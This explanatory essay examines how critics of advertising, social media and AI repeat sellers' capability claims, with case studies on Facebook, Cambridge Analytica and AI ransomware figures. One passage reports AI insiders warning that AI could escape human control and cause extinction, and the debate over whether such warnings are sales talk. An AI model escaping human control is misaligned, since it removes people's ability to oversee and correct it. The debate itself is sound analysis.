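# When critics of technology repeat developers' capability claims: advertising, social media and AI

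## How criticism can repeat a seller's claims

Criti-hype is criticism of a technology that accepts the seller's account of its power and objects only to what that power will do. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word in *You're Doing It Wrong*, a 2021 Medium essay, and defined it as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Writers have since applied it to alarm about targeted advertising, social media and artificial intelligence. In all three fields, developers and sellers make capability claims, or statements of what a technology can do. When a critic adopts one without independent evidence, it becomes an inherited claim, though it may still be true.

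Journalists have taken claims that Facebook made to prospective advertisers and reported them as bad news. The company kept a web page of "success stories" for these advertisers, several of them from political campaigns. In one, Facebook credited link and video ads with "a 22% increase in Hispanic support" for Rick Scott, the Republican governor of Florida. In another, about Senator Pat Toomey's re-election in Pennsylvania in 2016, it claimed it could "significantly shift voter intent". The Intercept's *Facebook Quietly Hid Webpages Bragging of Ability to Influence Elections* (2018) contrasted the case studies with Mark Zuckerberg's earlier statement that it was "crazy" to think Facebook influenced the 2016 presidential election. Kelly, in *Facebook Brags About Its Ability to Swing Elections*, repeated the Toomey story in a similarly critical way. Neither article discusses how Facebook measured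 the shift.

### From sales pitch to warning

Vinsel's central observation is that many critics of a technology accept its boosters' claims about how powerful it is. Boosters promise that a product will transform society, and these critics warn that the same transformation is a threat. Because both sides assume the product has this power, they don't argue about whether it does. Vinsel's targets included Shoshana Zuboff's writing on "surveillance capitalism" and the documentary *The Social Dilemma*.

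The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow made the same point about Facebook's critics later in 2021, in Pluralistic's *Facebook thrives on criticism of "disinformation"*. Critics told the public that Facebook's data and machine learning slid disinformation past people's critical faculties, and Facebook told advertisers that it could do the same with their ads. Doctorow found it odd that the critics agreed with Facebook on this, because they accused it of lying about nearly everything else. He argued that the agreement suits Facebook, since a company that has to choose between looking like a brainwasher and looking like a con artist with useless ads to sell will prefer the first. He quoted the Facebook investor Peter Thiel: "I'd rather be seen as evil than incompetent." This is a guess about Facebook's motive, but a company that sells ads clearly benefits when people believe its ads work.

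Critics were repeating sellers' claims before the internet existed. Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957) alarmed Americans about the psychologists who worked for advertisers. Doctorow recounts that Packard also admitted these researchers "were sometimes prone to oversell themselves". One of them, John Dollard of Yale, accused colleagues of promising advertisers "a mild form of omnipotence".

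Vinsel complains not only of inaccuracy but also that imagined harms take attention from harms that people already suffer. Vinsel borrows the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries", or "problems that it would be nice to have". The science writer John Horgan gives some of Brock's examples in Scientific American's *Premature Freak-Outs about Techno-Enhancement*, including how people will fight boredom once biotechnology has greatly lengthened their lives and how they will protect their privacy once machines make telepathy possible. Brock contrasts these worries with the "actual agonies" of the present, among them collapsing ecosystems and growing inequality of wealth.

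Criticism that accepts a seller's claims could lead lawmakers to overlook the harms a technology already causes. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) classes emotion recognition as "Impossible AI", meaning systems for tasks that no system can do, because people do not express emotions in any uniform way. Senator Jeff Merkley had warned that governments could use the technology to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. A hypothetical ban on emotion recognition at protests, prompted by that fear, would still let employers use it in hiring and police use it in other investigations, where its errors harm people. The ban would also lend official support to the manufacturers' main claim, that the technology can read emotions. In a real case that the paper describes, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, but campaigners brought the debate back to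 harms that the technology already causes.

Research funding helps explain why scholars join in. Vinsel gives two examples. The American agencies behind the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, reserved 3 to 5 percent of its annual budget for research on its ethical, legal and social implications. Public nanotechnology programmes also paid researchers to think about the social effects of things that largely did not exist yet. Scholars who expect a technology to change very little have a weak case for a grant to study the changes. The genome years also produced dramatic forecasts. Horgan recalls that in 1998 the biologist Lee Silver warned that humanity might split into two species, the "GenRich" and the "Naturals". By the time of Horgan's column, American regulators had approved nine gene therapies, mostly for rare physical disorders.

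Neil Selwyn, who researches education technology at Monash University, wrote NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* in response to a later essay by Vinsel. Selwyn admits that he too is tempted to write critiques of emotion-detecting AI and brainwave headbands in classrooms without checking whether schools use them. Hardly any schools do, but such topics bring citations, book contracts and funders. Vinsel proposes starting with people who are suffering and only then looking for the technologies involved. Selwyn mostly agrees, but grants that somebody should monitor technologies that may be coming.

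Vinsel's 2021 essay grants that people often underestimate the real risks of technology. Horgan similarly concedes that society cannot always settle what a technology could do before asking how to respond, because by then it may be too late to act. These qualifications matter because calling a concern a "wishful worry" is itself a judgement about capability, and it can be wrong. Vinsel, for example, thought in 2021 that enthusiasm for AI was fading. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) counts any claim about performance or capability as AI hype if it lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. By that definition, a claim can be hype when a company makes it and later turn out to be correct.

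Techdirt's *A Guide For Tech Journalists* (2022) gives the conventional advice to "explore why the claims might not be true". Some critics consider accuracy irrelevant. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, rejects the conventional approach entirely, arguing that hype, accurate or not, does harm by concentrating power and resources in the AI industry and by spreading AI through one sector after another, and that the right response is to organise against it. Green may well be right that hype concentrates power. But people who organise against a technology still have to decide which of its harms to fight first, and they can hardly do that without some view of what it can do.

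### Outside critics and worried insiders

At first, the charge of criti-hype was made mainly against outsiders. In Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype*, Doctorow accused Barack Obama of it after a speech at Stanford in which Obama blamed "the algorithm" for the rise of conspiratorial thinking. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* makes a similar complaint, without using the term, about Senator Bernie Sanders, whose staff warned in a report that AI could "replace up to 97 million jobs in 10 years". The article uses the phrase "critics, not skeptics" for politicians who fear AI's effects and believe its promoters.

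In 2026 a second meaning of Vinsel's term became prominent. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned of a high chance that AI would escape human control and cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and has not resigned, put the probability of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour quoted Vinsel's definition and applied it to Coxon and Hubinger. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, redefined the word as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode built on Vinsel's essay, had already treated talk of AI doom as something people say "when they're selling something".

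Accusing an outside critic of repeating a seller's claims is different from accusing an insider of advertising, and evidence for one accusation does little to support the other. To show that an outside critic has repeated a seller's claim, one has to trace the claim to the seller and then look for independent support. The critic's sincerity is irrelevant. An insider such as Hubinger doesn't need to take claims from a press release, so the accusation has to be either that the speaker wants to sell the product or that the warning helps sell it regardless of intent. Showing intent requires evidence about what the speaker believes and stands to gain, while showing that the warning helps sales requires evidence that warnings attract customers or investors.

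Seymour immediately drops the charge of bad faith, writing that people like Coxon and Hubinger "really believe all they say". His remaining argument is partly about effects and partly about AI itself. He argues that a language model has no goals of its own and so cannot have the motives that the extinction story requires. Asking who profits cannot settle whether he is right about language models. Jones treats AI-built bioweapons and AI attacks on infrastructure as serious risks, and objects mainly to round numbers given without evidence.

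### Finding people and changing them

Claims about targeting often combine three abilities: predicting a trait, such as whether someone is anxious or about to buy a fridge; reaching that person with a message; and getting them to think or do something they would not otherwise have thought or done. Success at the first two is little evidence of the third, but the consultancy Cambridge Analytica did not distinguish between them in its pitch, and neither did many of its critics.

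Doctorow draws the line between the second and the third. Technology companies may not persuade people, he argues, but they are "indisputably good at finding them". Advertisers can find people who have just been reading fridge reviews, but most of those people already want a fridge. As targeting improves, a larger share of the audience would have bought one without the ad, and a simple count of buyers looks more impressive.

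Separating reach from persuasion also helps with estimates of harm. Doctorow cites a 2017 calculation by the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow about false news stories in the 2016 election. They calculated that if one such story persuaded people about as well as one television campaign ad, the stories in their database would have moved vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point. They estimated reach from data but assumed how persuasive the stories were. A reader who thinks false stories are ten times as persuasive as campaign ads can multiply the result by ten and get tenths of a point.

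### Reading an effect

The relevant measure of the third ability is the incremental effect, the difference between what happened with the message and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the same person in both conditions, so researchers compare groups. In an invented example, a shop finds 20,000 people who have read fridge reviews and splits them at random into two equal groups. Of the 10,000 who see its ad, 420 buy a fridge, compared with 400 of the 10,000 who don't see it. Because the split is random, the groups should differ only in the ad and by chance. The shop could boast that 420 people bought a fridge after seeing its ad, but the best estimate of the ad's incremental effect is 20 extra purchases.

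The shop can describe those 20 sales as a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the share of buyers, from 4.0% to 4.2%, or as a relative rise of 5%. Sellers have a reason to prefer the larger number, and so do critics who want to alarm people. Facebook's "22% increase in Hispanic support" could mean either a relative rise or a rise in percentage points. If Scott had started at 40%, the first would have taken him to about 49% and the second to 62%. Facebook also gives no comparison group, so the increase may include voters who came to support him for other reasons.

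The Toomey story raises the same difficulty. Facebook described its creative strategy as "an essential component" of a victory by fewer than 100,000 votes out of nearly 6 million. To decide the race, the ads would have had to bring out as many extra Toomey voters as the margin, or persuade half that many of his opponent's voters to switch to him. That is possible, since a small effect can decide a close race, but the margin shows only how large an effect would have been enough. Toomey's campaign had also outspent its opponent by more than two to one on digital content.

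A confidence interval accounts for luck by giving the range of effect sizes that a study's data are compatible with. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of a study. For the invented fridge trial, it runs from about −0.35 to +0.75 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with no effect, which a headline might report, but also with a gain of 0.75 points, almost a fifth more sales. With a million people in each group and the same shares of buyers, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.15 to 0.25 points, and the shop could be fairly sure that the ad worked, but only a little.

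When a study reports no effect, the width of its confidence interval matters as much as the result. Only a narrow interval around zero rules out large effects, so a sceptic who cites a study with a wide interval as proof that targeting fails is also making an unsupported claim.

The evidence on these questions comes in several kinds:

- Company statements and scandals show what sellers claimed and what critics took from them.
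- Prediction studies measure how accurately software can infer a trait such as personality from someone's data.
- Randomized tests of commercial ads can show how many purchases an ad added.
- Survey experiments test whether a tailored political message moves stated opinions more than an untailored one.
- Field experiments look for changes in votes, turnout or attitudes in ordinary life.
- Chatbot experiments measure how far a conversation with an AI model shifts people's views, and some check whether the shift lasts.
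- Outside tests of AI models check whether a model can do what its developer says.
- Developers' records of past warnings help to show how much weight their next one deserves.

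## Company statements and scandals that critics relied on

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired Harvard business professor, argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that Google, Facebook and their imitators predict what people will do and now also steer them towards it. By her account, the companies collect data about people's lives and turn whatever they don't need for improving their services into predictions. They sell these in what she calls "behavioural futures markets", a phrase quoted in the Guardian's interview with her, *'The goal is to automate us'* (2019). Advertisers, the main customers, will pay more for a nearly certain prediction, so the companies have a reason to make their predictions come true.

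In her New York Times essay "You Are Now Remotely Controlled", Zuboff (2020) wrote that people had become "targets for remote control". Her evidence comes almost entirely from the companies and the people who worked for them: two experiments that Facebook ran on its users, a game that began inside Google, two leaked Facebook documents, and a former Cambridge Analytica employee's testimony. She also cites Google's revenue, which grew by 3,590 percent between 2000 and 2004 as the company learned to sell targeted ads. That growth shows that advertisers wanted the ads, but revenue would have grown just as much if the ads had mostly reached people who were already shopping.

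Jeff Orlowski's Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* brought the argument to a much larger audience later in 2020. Zuboff appears in it alongside former employees of Google, Facebook and Twitter, who explain how they designed products to hold people's attention. In acted scenes, three men at a control desk play the algorithm and decide what to put on a teenager's phone. Former employees are good witnesses to what their teams were trying to do, which was mostly to increase attention. But a product that keeps someone scrolling for another hour has not necessarily changed how that person votes or shops. Zuboff cited Facebook's own experiments in the film, as she had in her essay, as evidence that the company could alter feelings and behaviour.

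### The emotional contagion experiment

The better known of the two experiments ran for a week in January 2012, while the other encouraged people to vote in a midterm election. In the better-known one, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock tested whether emotions spread between people who are not interacting in person. They removed some friends' posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. One group saw fewer posts with positive words, and another saw fewer with negative words. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being left out when the person loaded the feed. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Software then counted the positive and negative words in the users' own posts.

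Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words was 0.1 percentage points lower than the control group's, which was a little over 5 percent. The average participant wrote only about 200 words that week, so this meant about one fewer positive word for every five people. Their share of negative words was 0.04 points higher. When the researchers removed negative posts instead, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3 percent less altogether, which may have interested Facebook more because the company depends on its users' posts.

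Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals ordinarily differ. By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect. The largest effects on emotional words in the Facebook experiment had a d of about 0.02. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about seven centimetres, so a d of 0.02 would be a height difference of about 1.4 millimetres. Suppose someone picks one person at random from each group and guesses that the one from the control group wrote more positively. If the data follow a bell curve, the guess will be right about 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

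The result was still statistically significant because, with about 155,000 people in each group, even a tiny difference can be distinguished from chance. "Massive-scale" in the paper's title refers to the number of people involved, but a reader could easily think it describes the effect.

Kramer and colleagues acknowledged that the effects were small but gave two reasons why they might matter. First, the intervention was mild, since people could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages, and many other things affect a person's mood during the day. Second, Facebook had so many users that in early 2013 even an effect size of d = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. A stronger or longer intervention might well do more, although a single week's data can't show how much more. Facebook's scale is a good reason to worry about slight shifts across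 a whole population, but it doesn't support the idea that Facebook can take control of an individual.

Zuboff writes that Facebook "planted subliminal cues" in these experiments, in the second case to make people feel sadder or happier, and that its researchers celebrated having bypassed users' awareness. In the mood experiment, the researchers held back friends' posts rather than planting anything. Her claim about awareness does follow the researchers, who wrote that people came to experience the same emotions "without their awareness", although they had only counted words and had not asked anyone what they felt or noticed. Zuboff accepted their most dramatic interpretation of the result and left out the effect sizes, which were in the same three-page paper.

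The public outcry in 2014 was mostly about how the study was conducted. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, a textbook account of the affair, describes complaints that participants had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside review. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma (2014), wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. These complaints don't depend on the effect size, because a company that secretly experiments on people's moods can wrong them even if their moods hardly change.

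### Pokémon Go and the leaked documents

Players of Pokémon Go, released in July 2016, really did go where a company wanted them to. The game laid a virtual map over real streets, and players walked to places called PokéStops to advance. Zuboff reports that McDonald's, Starbucks and local pizza restaurants paid for "footfall", much as advertisers pay websites for clicks. She calls the players "pawns" in a test of behaviour modification.

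But these people had downloaded a game about walking to places, so a game designer could expect them to turn up at a street corner with a reward on it, without needing a psychological profile. A restaurant also can't learn from footfall how many visitors would have come anyway or how many bought something. Sponsors weren't the game's only source of income either. Jacobin's *The Profit in the PokéStop* (2016) put in-game purchases at $1.6 million a day in the United States alone. Zuboff's complaint about secrecy is stronger, because players can't take into account that a restaurant has paid for their visit if they don't know it has.

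The leaked documents contain Facebook's own claims about what it could do. In 2017 The Australian obtained the first, which concerned 6.4 million young Australians and New Zealanders. In it, Facebook executives wrote that the company could monitor posts, pictures and other activity to work out when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", and so when they needed a "confidence boost". Zuboff adds that the company matched its ads to each emotional phase for "the maximum probability of guaranteed sales". Facebook denied these practices, and a former product manager accused it of lying.

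Even if the product manager was right, the executives had described an ability to detect moods, which is disturbing in itself. But that doesn't show that a well-timed ad sold more to an anxious young person, and Zuboff cites no comparison with similar young people who didn't see one.

The second document became public in 2018 and described a "prediction engine" that made more than 6 million predictions per second. One service, "loyalty prediction", picked out customers who were "at risk" of changing brands so that advertisers could reach them before they switched. Zuboff presents this as a way to "alter the course of the future". The number of predictions per second is a measure of computing capacity. It doesn't show how many of the predictions were right, or whether the customers who got a message stayed because of it. Zuboff's warning is an inherited claim, almost unchanged from Facebook's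 promise to advertisers that it could keep their customers loyal.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy in the British group SCL. In 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told a conference in New York that the company had a model to predict the personality of every adult in the United States. In its marketing material, SCL claimed "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans." The company's pitch drew on research in which academics had predicted personality from Facebook likes.

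Christopher Wylie, a former employee turned whistleblower, said in 2018 that the company had harvested millions of Facebook profiles and built models to "target their inner demons". In the headline of its interview with him, the Observer called the result "Steve Bannon's psychological warfare tool". Bannon was a strategist who had helped to run Donald Trump's campaign. Zuboff quoted and endorsed Wylie's term "information warfare". Wylie and Nix disagreed completely about whether the company's work was something to be proud of, but they described its power in much the same way.

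Microtargeting had a better reputation a few years earlier. Rob Lucas writes in *The Surveillance Business* that Barack Obama's campaigns had pioneered it "to their great advantage", and that Facebook came to be seen as serving populism when data scientists, sometimes the same ones, went to work for Trump and for Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit. Even this account assumes that microtargeting helped Obama. He won two elections, but that doesn't show which parts of his campaigns helped him win.

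Investigators were eventually able to compare Cambridge Analytica's claims with its records. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), went through 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, then tried to reconstruct how SCL had processed personal data. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, reported the results in a final letter to Parliament in October 2020.

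The Facebook data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University who had built an app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app, and Facebook also let it collect data about their friends, unless the friends had blocked this in their settings. Facebook estimated that the app reached up to 87 million people in all. Kogan modeled how quiz answers related to Facebook likes, then used the model to estimate the personalities of friends who had never taken the quiz.

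In June 2014 Kogan's company signed a contract to sell data to SCL. The two firms matched the Facebook profiles with American voter records by name, date of birth and location. SCL obtained information on about 30 million voters, including scores for party preference, voting frequency and predicted personality. It used such scores to find groups of similar people that campaigns could show ads to.

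SCL had a great deal of other data, most of it bought from commercial suppliers. The ICO found evidence that by September 2015 its holdings included the following:

| Data | Points per person | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Voter files | about 50 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from Acxiom and Infogroup | about 500 | 160 million |
| Consumer data from DataTrust | 3,000 | 100 million |
| Facebook likes | 570 | 30 million |
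| Personality inventories | 10 | 30 million |

At most 30 million people could have appeared in all five sets, and each of them would have had about 4,100 data points. The ICO did not have a complete list, so it concluded only that SCL's figure of 5,000 points for 230 million adults "may have been an exaggeration". Even if the figure were true, it would be a poor guide to the company's abilities, because thousands of facts about someone's shopping may add very little to a prediction of how that person will vote.

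SCL's methods were also ordinary. Its analysts downloaded free software libraries and tried one standard model after another to see which predicted best, a procedure the ICO called well established among data scientists. The ICO found no proprietary technology in the work. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to build them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Predictive models often have this weakness because they pick up accidental patterns in their training data.

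In internal messages, some of SCL's own staff questioned how accurate or reliable the processing was and expressed concern about the difference between what the company's leaders said in public and what it could do. These employees had seen the models at work, and unlike Nix, they were not addressing customers.

Denham found no evidence that the company took part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early work on membership data from the UK Independence Party. Kogan had supplied SCL with data about registered American voters, which was no use in a British campaign. Denham suspected that the 2016 US presidential campaign was among those that had used some of Kogan's data or models, but her investigators could not determine which of his data, if any, had gone into any specific part of a campaign.

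Within days, commentators overstated the letter in opposite directions. The former Labour MP Ian Lucas (2020), in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions*, wrote that the regulator had "finally confirmed" the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data in support of Trump's election. Denham had written only that she suspected it. The International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) reported that she had found no misuse in either the Brexit campaign or the presidential election. That omits her suspicion about 2016 and gives a misleading picture of a case in which Facebook had paid a £500,000 penalty, SCL had been fined £18,000 for defying an enforcement notice, and Nix could not act as a company director for seven years.

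Neither reading addresses whether the ads changed votes, because the ICO, which enforces data protection law, did not measure whether they changed anybody's mind. Its findings are strong evidence against the story of a secret and uniquely powerful technique, but the ads could still have had an effect, since ordinary techniques sometimes work.

### Monopoly instead of mind control

Cory Doctorow published *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), a short book against Zuboff's thesis, about five weeks before Denham's letter. In it he complains that critics distrust everything the technology companies say except their sales literature, and he repeated the complaint about Facebook's critics in 2021. He also doesn't accept the companies' enormous sales as proof that the ads work, because advertisers might share a popular delusion, or the companies might have so much control over commerce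 and communications that advertisers have to buy from them.

Doctorow himself attributes the companies' power to monopoly. In Pluralistic's *Surveillance Capitalism is just capitalism, plus surveillance* (2020), he argues that if the company that dominates web search gives wrong answers, people will believe them because of that dominance. Four or five companies can easily agree on the laws they want, and they have the money to get them. The people who understand such an industry well enough to regulate it have probably worked for one of its leading firms.

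Companies also gain power through lock-in, the technical and legal barriers that stop customers from leaving a product or using it as they like. Apple decides which apps will run on an iPhone, so the Chinese government ordered it to remove apps that protected people's privacy from the state, and Apple did. This had serious consequences for Chinese users, and neither Apple nor the government had to change anyone's mind.

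Doctorow reads Zuboff as thinking that the companies' hold over behaviour puts them beyond the reach of traditional remedies such as breakups. He thinks competition law is the right remedy, and fears that her diagnosis would leave the companies stronger. Many proposals to police online speech already require systems that only the largest companies can afford, so they depend on those companies staying large. A breakup should weaken the companies' control if it comes from dominance, but not if it comes from data and machine learning, since ten smaller Facebooks with the same data should each have it.

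Doctorow's argument has gaps. He shows that ads could be weak despite large sales and confident brochures, but not that they are weak. His image of a "mind-control ray" is also cruder than much of what Zuboff describes, although her talk of "remote control" encourages this caricature. She also writes of "tuning" and "herding", and a company might herd a large population by moving each member very slightly. The two explanations can also overlap, since a dominant search engine that ranks a false answer first changes what people believe.

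In *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2020) addresses whether the problem is surveillance capitalism or monopoly and answers, "I think it's both." He considers surveillance capitalism "incompatible with a free society" for reasons that Zuboff makes clear, and he also considers the acceptance of monopolies extremely damaging.

A good part of Zuboff's case holds even if advertising turns out to persuade people only weakly. She can cite outsiders who checked what the companies collect. The Wall Street Journal tested phone apps and found that Facebook was receiving heart rates from one and data about menstrual cycles from another, without the users' knowledge. The Financial Times reported that companies and state agencies, including the American and Chinese militaries, had used a Microsoft database of 10 million facial images that people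 had never agreed to supply. Two of those companies were Chinese firms that sold equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where the state holds Uighurs in camps. People can object to these practices without a view on whether advertising works.

Doctorow agrees with her about this. He writes that being watched changes people's behaviour for the worse, and that those in power can use the companies' files on individuals to compromise their opponents. Blackmailing a dissident requires an embarrassing fact but no particular skill at persuasion. The claim that companies control people's behaviour, and so make them buy things or determine who wins elections, holds only if the companies are strongly persuasive.

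### Borrowed claims about AI

Zuboff's essay also repeats a claim about AI. She lists emotional states among the signals that companies extract from people, and says that "microexpressions", or brief movements of the face, convey them. Sellers of emotion recognition software say the same, and Senator Merkley accepted their claim in his warning about dissidents, but people don't show emotions in any uniform way.

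Critics have also borrowed numbers. In 2017 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the AI industry, took figures on automation from a consultancy. Consultancies don't usually develop the technology, but many sell advice to employers who fear adopting it too late, and a large estimate helps sell that advice. Such estimates are often based on the tasks that machines could technically perform, but the number of jobs employers will cut also depends on costs, demand and what else the workers do.

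Claims can grow as people repeat them, as a figure about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, shows. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells tools for managing cyber risk. Facebook had offered advertisers an ability that a critic then presented as a threat, but an alarming claim is already useful to Safe Security because its customers are buying protection.

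To arrive at the figure, the authors started with 2,811 recorded attacks and identified eight prominent criminal groups that they said used AI, including LockBit with 815 attacks and RansomHub with 548. The eight groups' totals add up to exactly 2,272, the number of attacks that the authors linked to "AI-enabled" groups and 80.83 percent of all those recorded. They therefore counted every attack by these groups, with or without evidence that AI had played a part in it. If a group had once used a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email, all its attacks would have counted.

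The evidence about the groups was thin in places. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the authors cited a web page whose title described the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". This was a forecast, but the statistic it was meant to support covered the previous two years. They also gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks, as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both spread through a flaw in Windows and neither used AI.

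That September, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers of a security trade site that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that the figure was based on "comprehensive, real-world data". The attacks were real, but AI's role was inferred from which groups had carried them out. Sivesind also wrote that attackers were deploying AI agents that could run entire ransomware campaigns on their own, but a count of attacks by group could not have shown this.

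Security researchers harshly criticised the paper in November. Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware groups, called it "almost complete nonsense" and wrote that it described almost every major group as using AI, wrongly and without evidence. MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reported. It also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*. Siegel replied that the main points were that attackers' use of AI was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it", although the paper had already reported a measurement to two decimal places.

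Siegel may well have been right that the use of AI was increasing. The critics had discredited a percentage, and a better count might have found AI in some of the same attacks. No count of attacks from 2023 and 2024 could show what later AI models can do.

### What a statement or a scandal can establish

A sales pitch is good evidence of what a company wants its customers to believe, and often of what it is trying to build. It can also be evidence of wrongdoing if the company knowingly exaggerated. But it is weak evidence that the product works. The claim may still be true, and a critic who dismisses it only because a seller made it has no better evidence than one who repeats it.

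The reliability of a leaked document depends on who wrote it and for whom, although leaks seem more trustworthy because the company didn't mean outsiders to see them. Facebook's staff had the same reasons to exaggerate in a confidential account of services for advertisers as in a public one. The doubts of SCL's staff deserve more weight, because people who earn their living from a product seldom gain by telling each other that it may not work. A company's published experiments are better evidence still, provided that readers look at the size of the effect. Kramer and colleagues reported an effect size of d = 0.02, so anyone could have checked the phrase "remote control" against it.

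Investigations of scandals are best at establishing what somebody did. Regulators can seize computers and question witnesses, which is how the ICO traced Kogan's data from a personality quiz to SCL's database. That was enough to identify misconduct and justify penalties, but more documents don't necessarily show what effect the data had. Even with 700 terabytes of material, investigators could not have worked out how many votes the ads changed unless somebody had kept a comparable group of voters from seeing the ads and recorded how both groups voted.

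## Predicting personality from data and matching ads to it

Cambridge Analytica's pitch drew on real academic research. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers to estimate their personality, intelligence, politics, sexual orientation and many other traits.

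### From likes to traits

The volunteers had used myPersonality, a Facebook app that offered psychological tests. A 20-item questionnaire gave most of them scores for openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability, and the researchers trained the model to predict these scores. They put the likes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things that people had liked, marking each like with a 1 and everything else with a 0. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, condensed the columns into 100 components, each of which summarises likes that tend to occur together. A regression then weighted the components so that their sum came as close as possible to the questionnaire score. The researchers always tested the model on people whose data they had not used to fit it.

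Not all the patterns were obvious. Liking curly fries, for example, was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5 percent of the users the researchers classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the model had to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether a user liked Britney Spears.

For traits with two categories, Kosinski and colleagues reported how often the model ranked a pair correctly. Given one gay man and one straight man, it gave the gay man the higher score 88 percent of the time. The figure for Democrats and Republicans was 85 percent, and chance would give 50 percent. The 88 percent is easy to misread as the share of men the model would label correctly. Only 4.3 percent of the men in the sample counted as gay. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and someone flags the 43 highest-scoring men in every 1,000, about 17 of those flagged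 would be gay and 26 would not. Picking men at random would find only about two gay men, so the model does far better than chance, but most of the labels would still be wrong.

Personality scores run along a scale, so the researchers reported the correlation between their predictions and the questionnaire scores, which is 0 if the predictions are useless and 1 if the two line up perfectly. It was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.3 for the other three traits. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a later meta-analysis that found similar correlations for the five traits, between 0.29 and 0.40.

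*Toward Psychoinformatics* points out that a correlation of 0.40 means that predictions and test scores share 16 percent of their variance (0.40 squared). If both follow bell curves, a person whom the model places above average in extraversion scores above average on the test about 63 percent of the time. An advertiser who targets only the tenth of people with the highest predicted scores does better, since about 77 percent of them would score above average. Likes are therefore a poor guide to any one person's personality, but advertisers can use them to assemble a group that leans towards extraversion.

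The questionnaire is also imperfect. When people took the openness test twice, their scores correlated at only 0.50, so the model's prediction, which correlated at 0.43 with the test score, was almost as good as a repeat test. For the other traits, the model did about half as well as a repeat test. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* repeats a more famous comparison, that software with 300 likes can judge someone's personality better than a spouse can. The comparison doesn't show how accurate either is, and half the volunteers in the 2013 study had 68 likes or fewer.

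### How often data brokers were right

Most advertisers have no personality scores. They buy ready-made audiences, such as "males 25-35" or "sports interested", from data brokers, who guess these attributes from the websites people visit. In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) checked more than 90 such audiences from 19 brokers, mostly against what survey panel members had said about themselves. They also asked six ad-buying platforms to show a charity's ad to Australian men aged 25 to 54, and checked who saw it.

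| Audience | Correct (%) | Share of population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25–54, through ad-buying platforms | 59 | 26.5 |
| Men aged 25–54, from brokers alone | 24.4 | 26.5 |
| Men | 42.3 | 50 |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7 | 10 |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7 | 18 |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0 | 18 |
| Interested in sport | 87.4 | 67 |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1 | 48 |
| Interested in travel | 72.8 | 56 |

The sports audience was the most accurate, but two-thirds of Australians would have qualified for it anyway. The brokers did worst on gender, where they were less accurate than random guessing. Shared computers explain some of this, since accuracy was 51.4 percent in households without children and 37.2 percent in households with them. The comparison may also be unfair to the brokers, because Neumann and colleagues took their 50 percent baseline from the general population, and a paid survey panel might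 contain more women than men. The baselines for interests are even rougher, such as using the share of Australians who own a passport as the baseline for travel.

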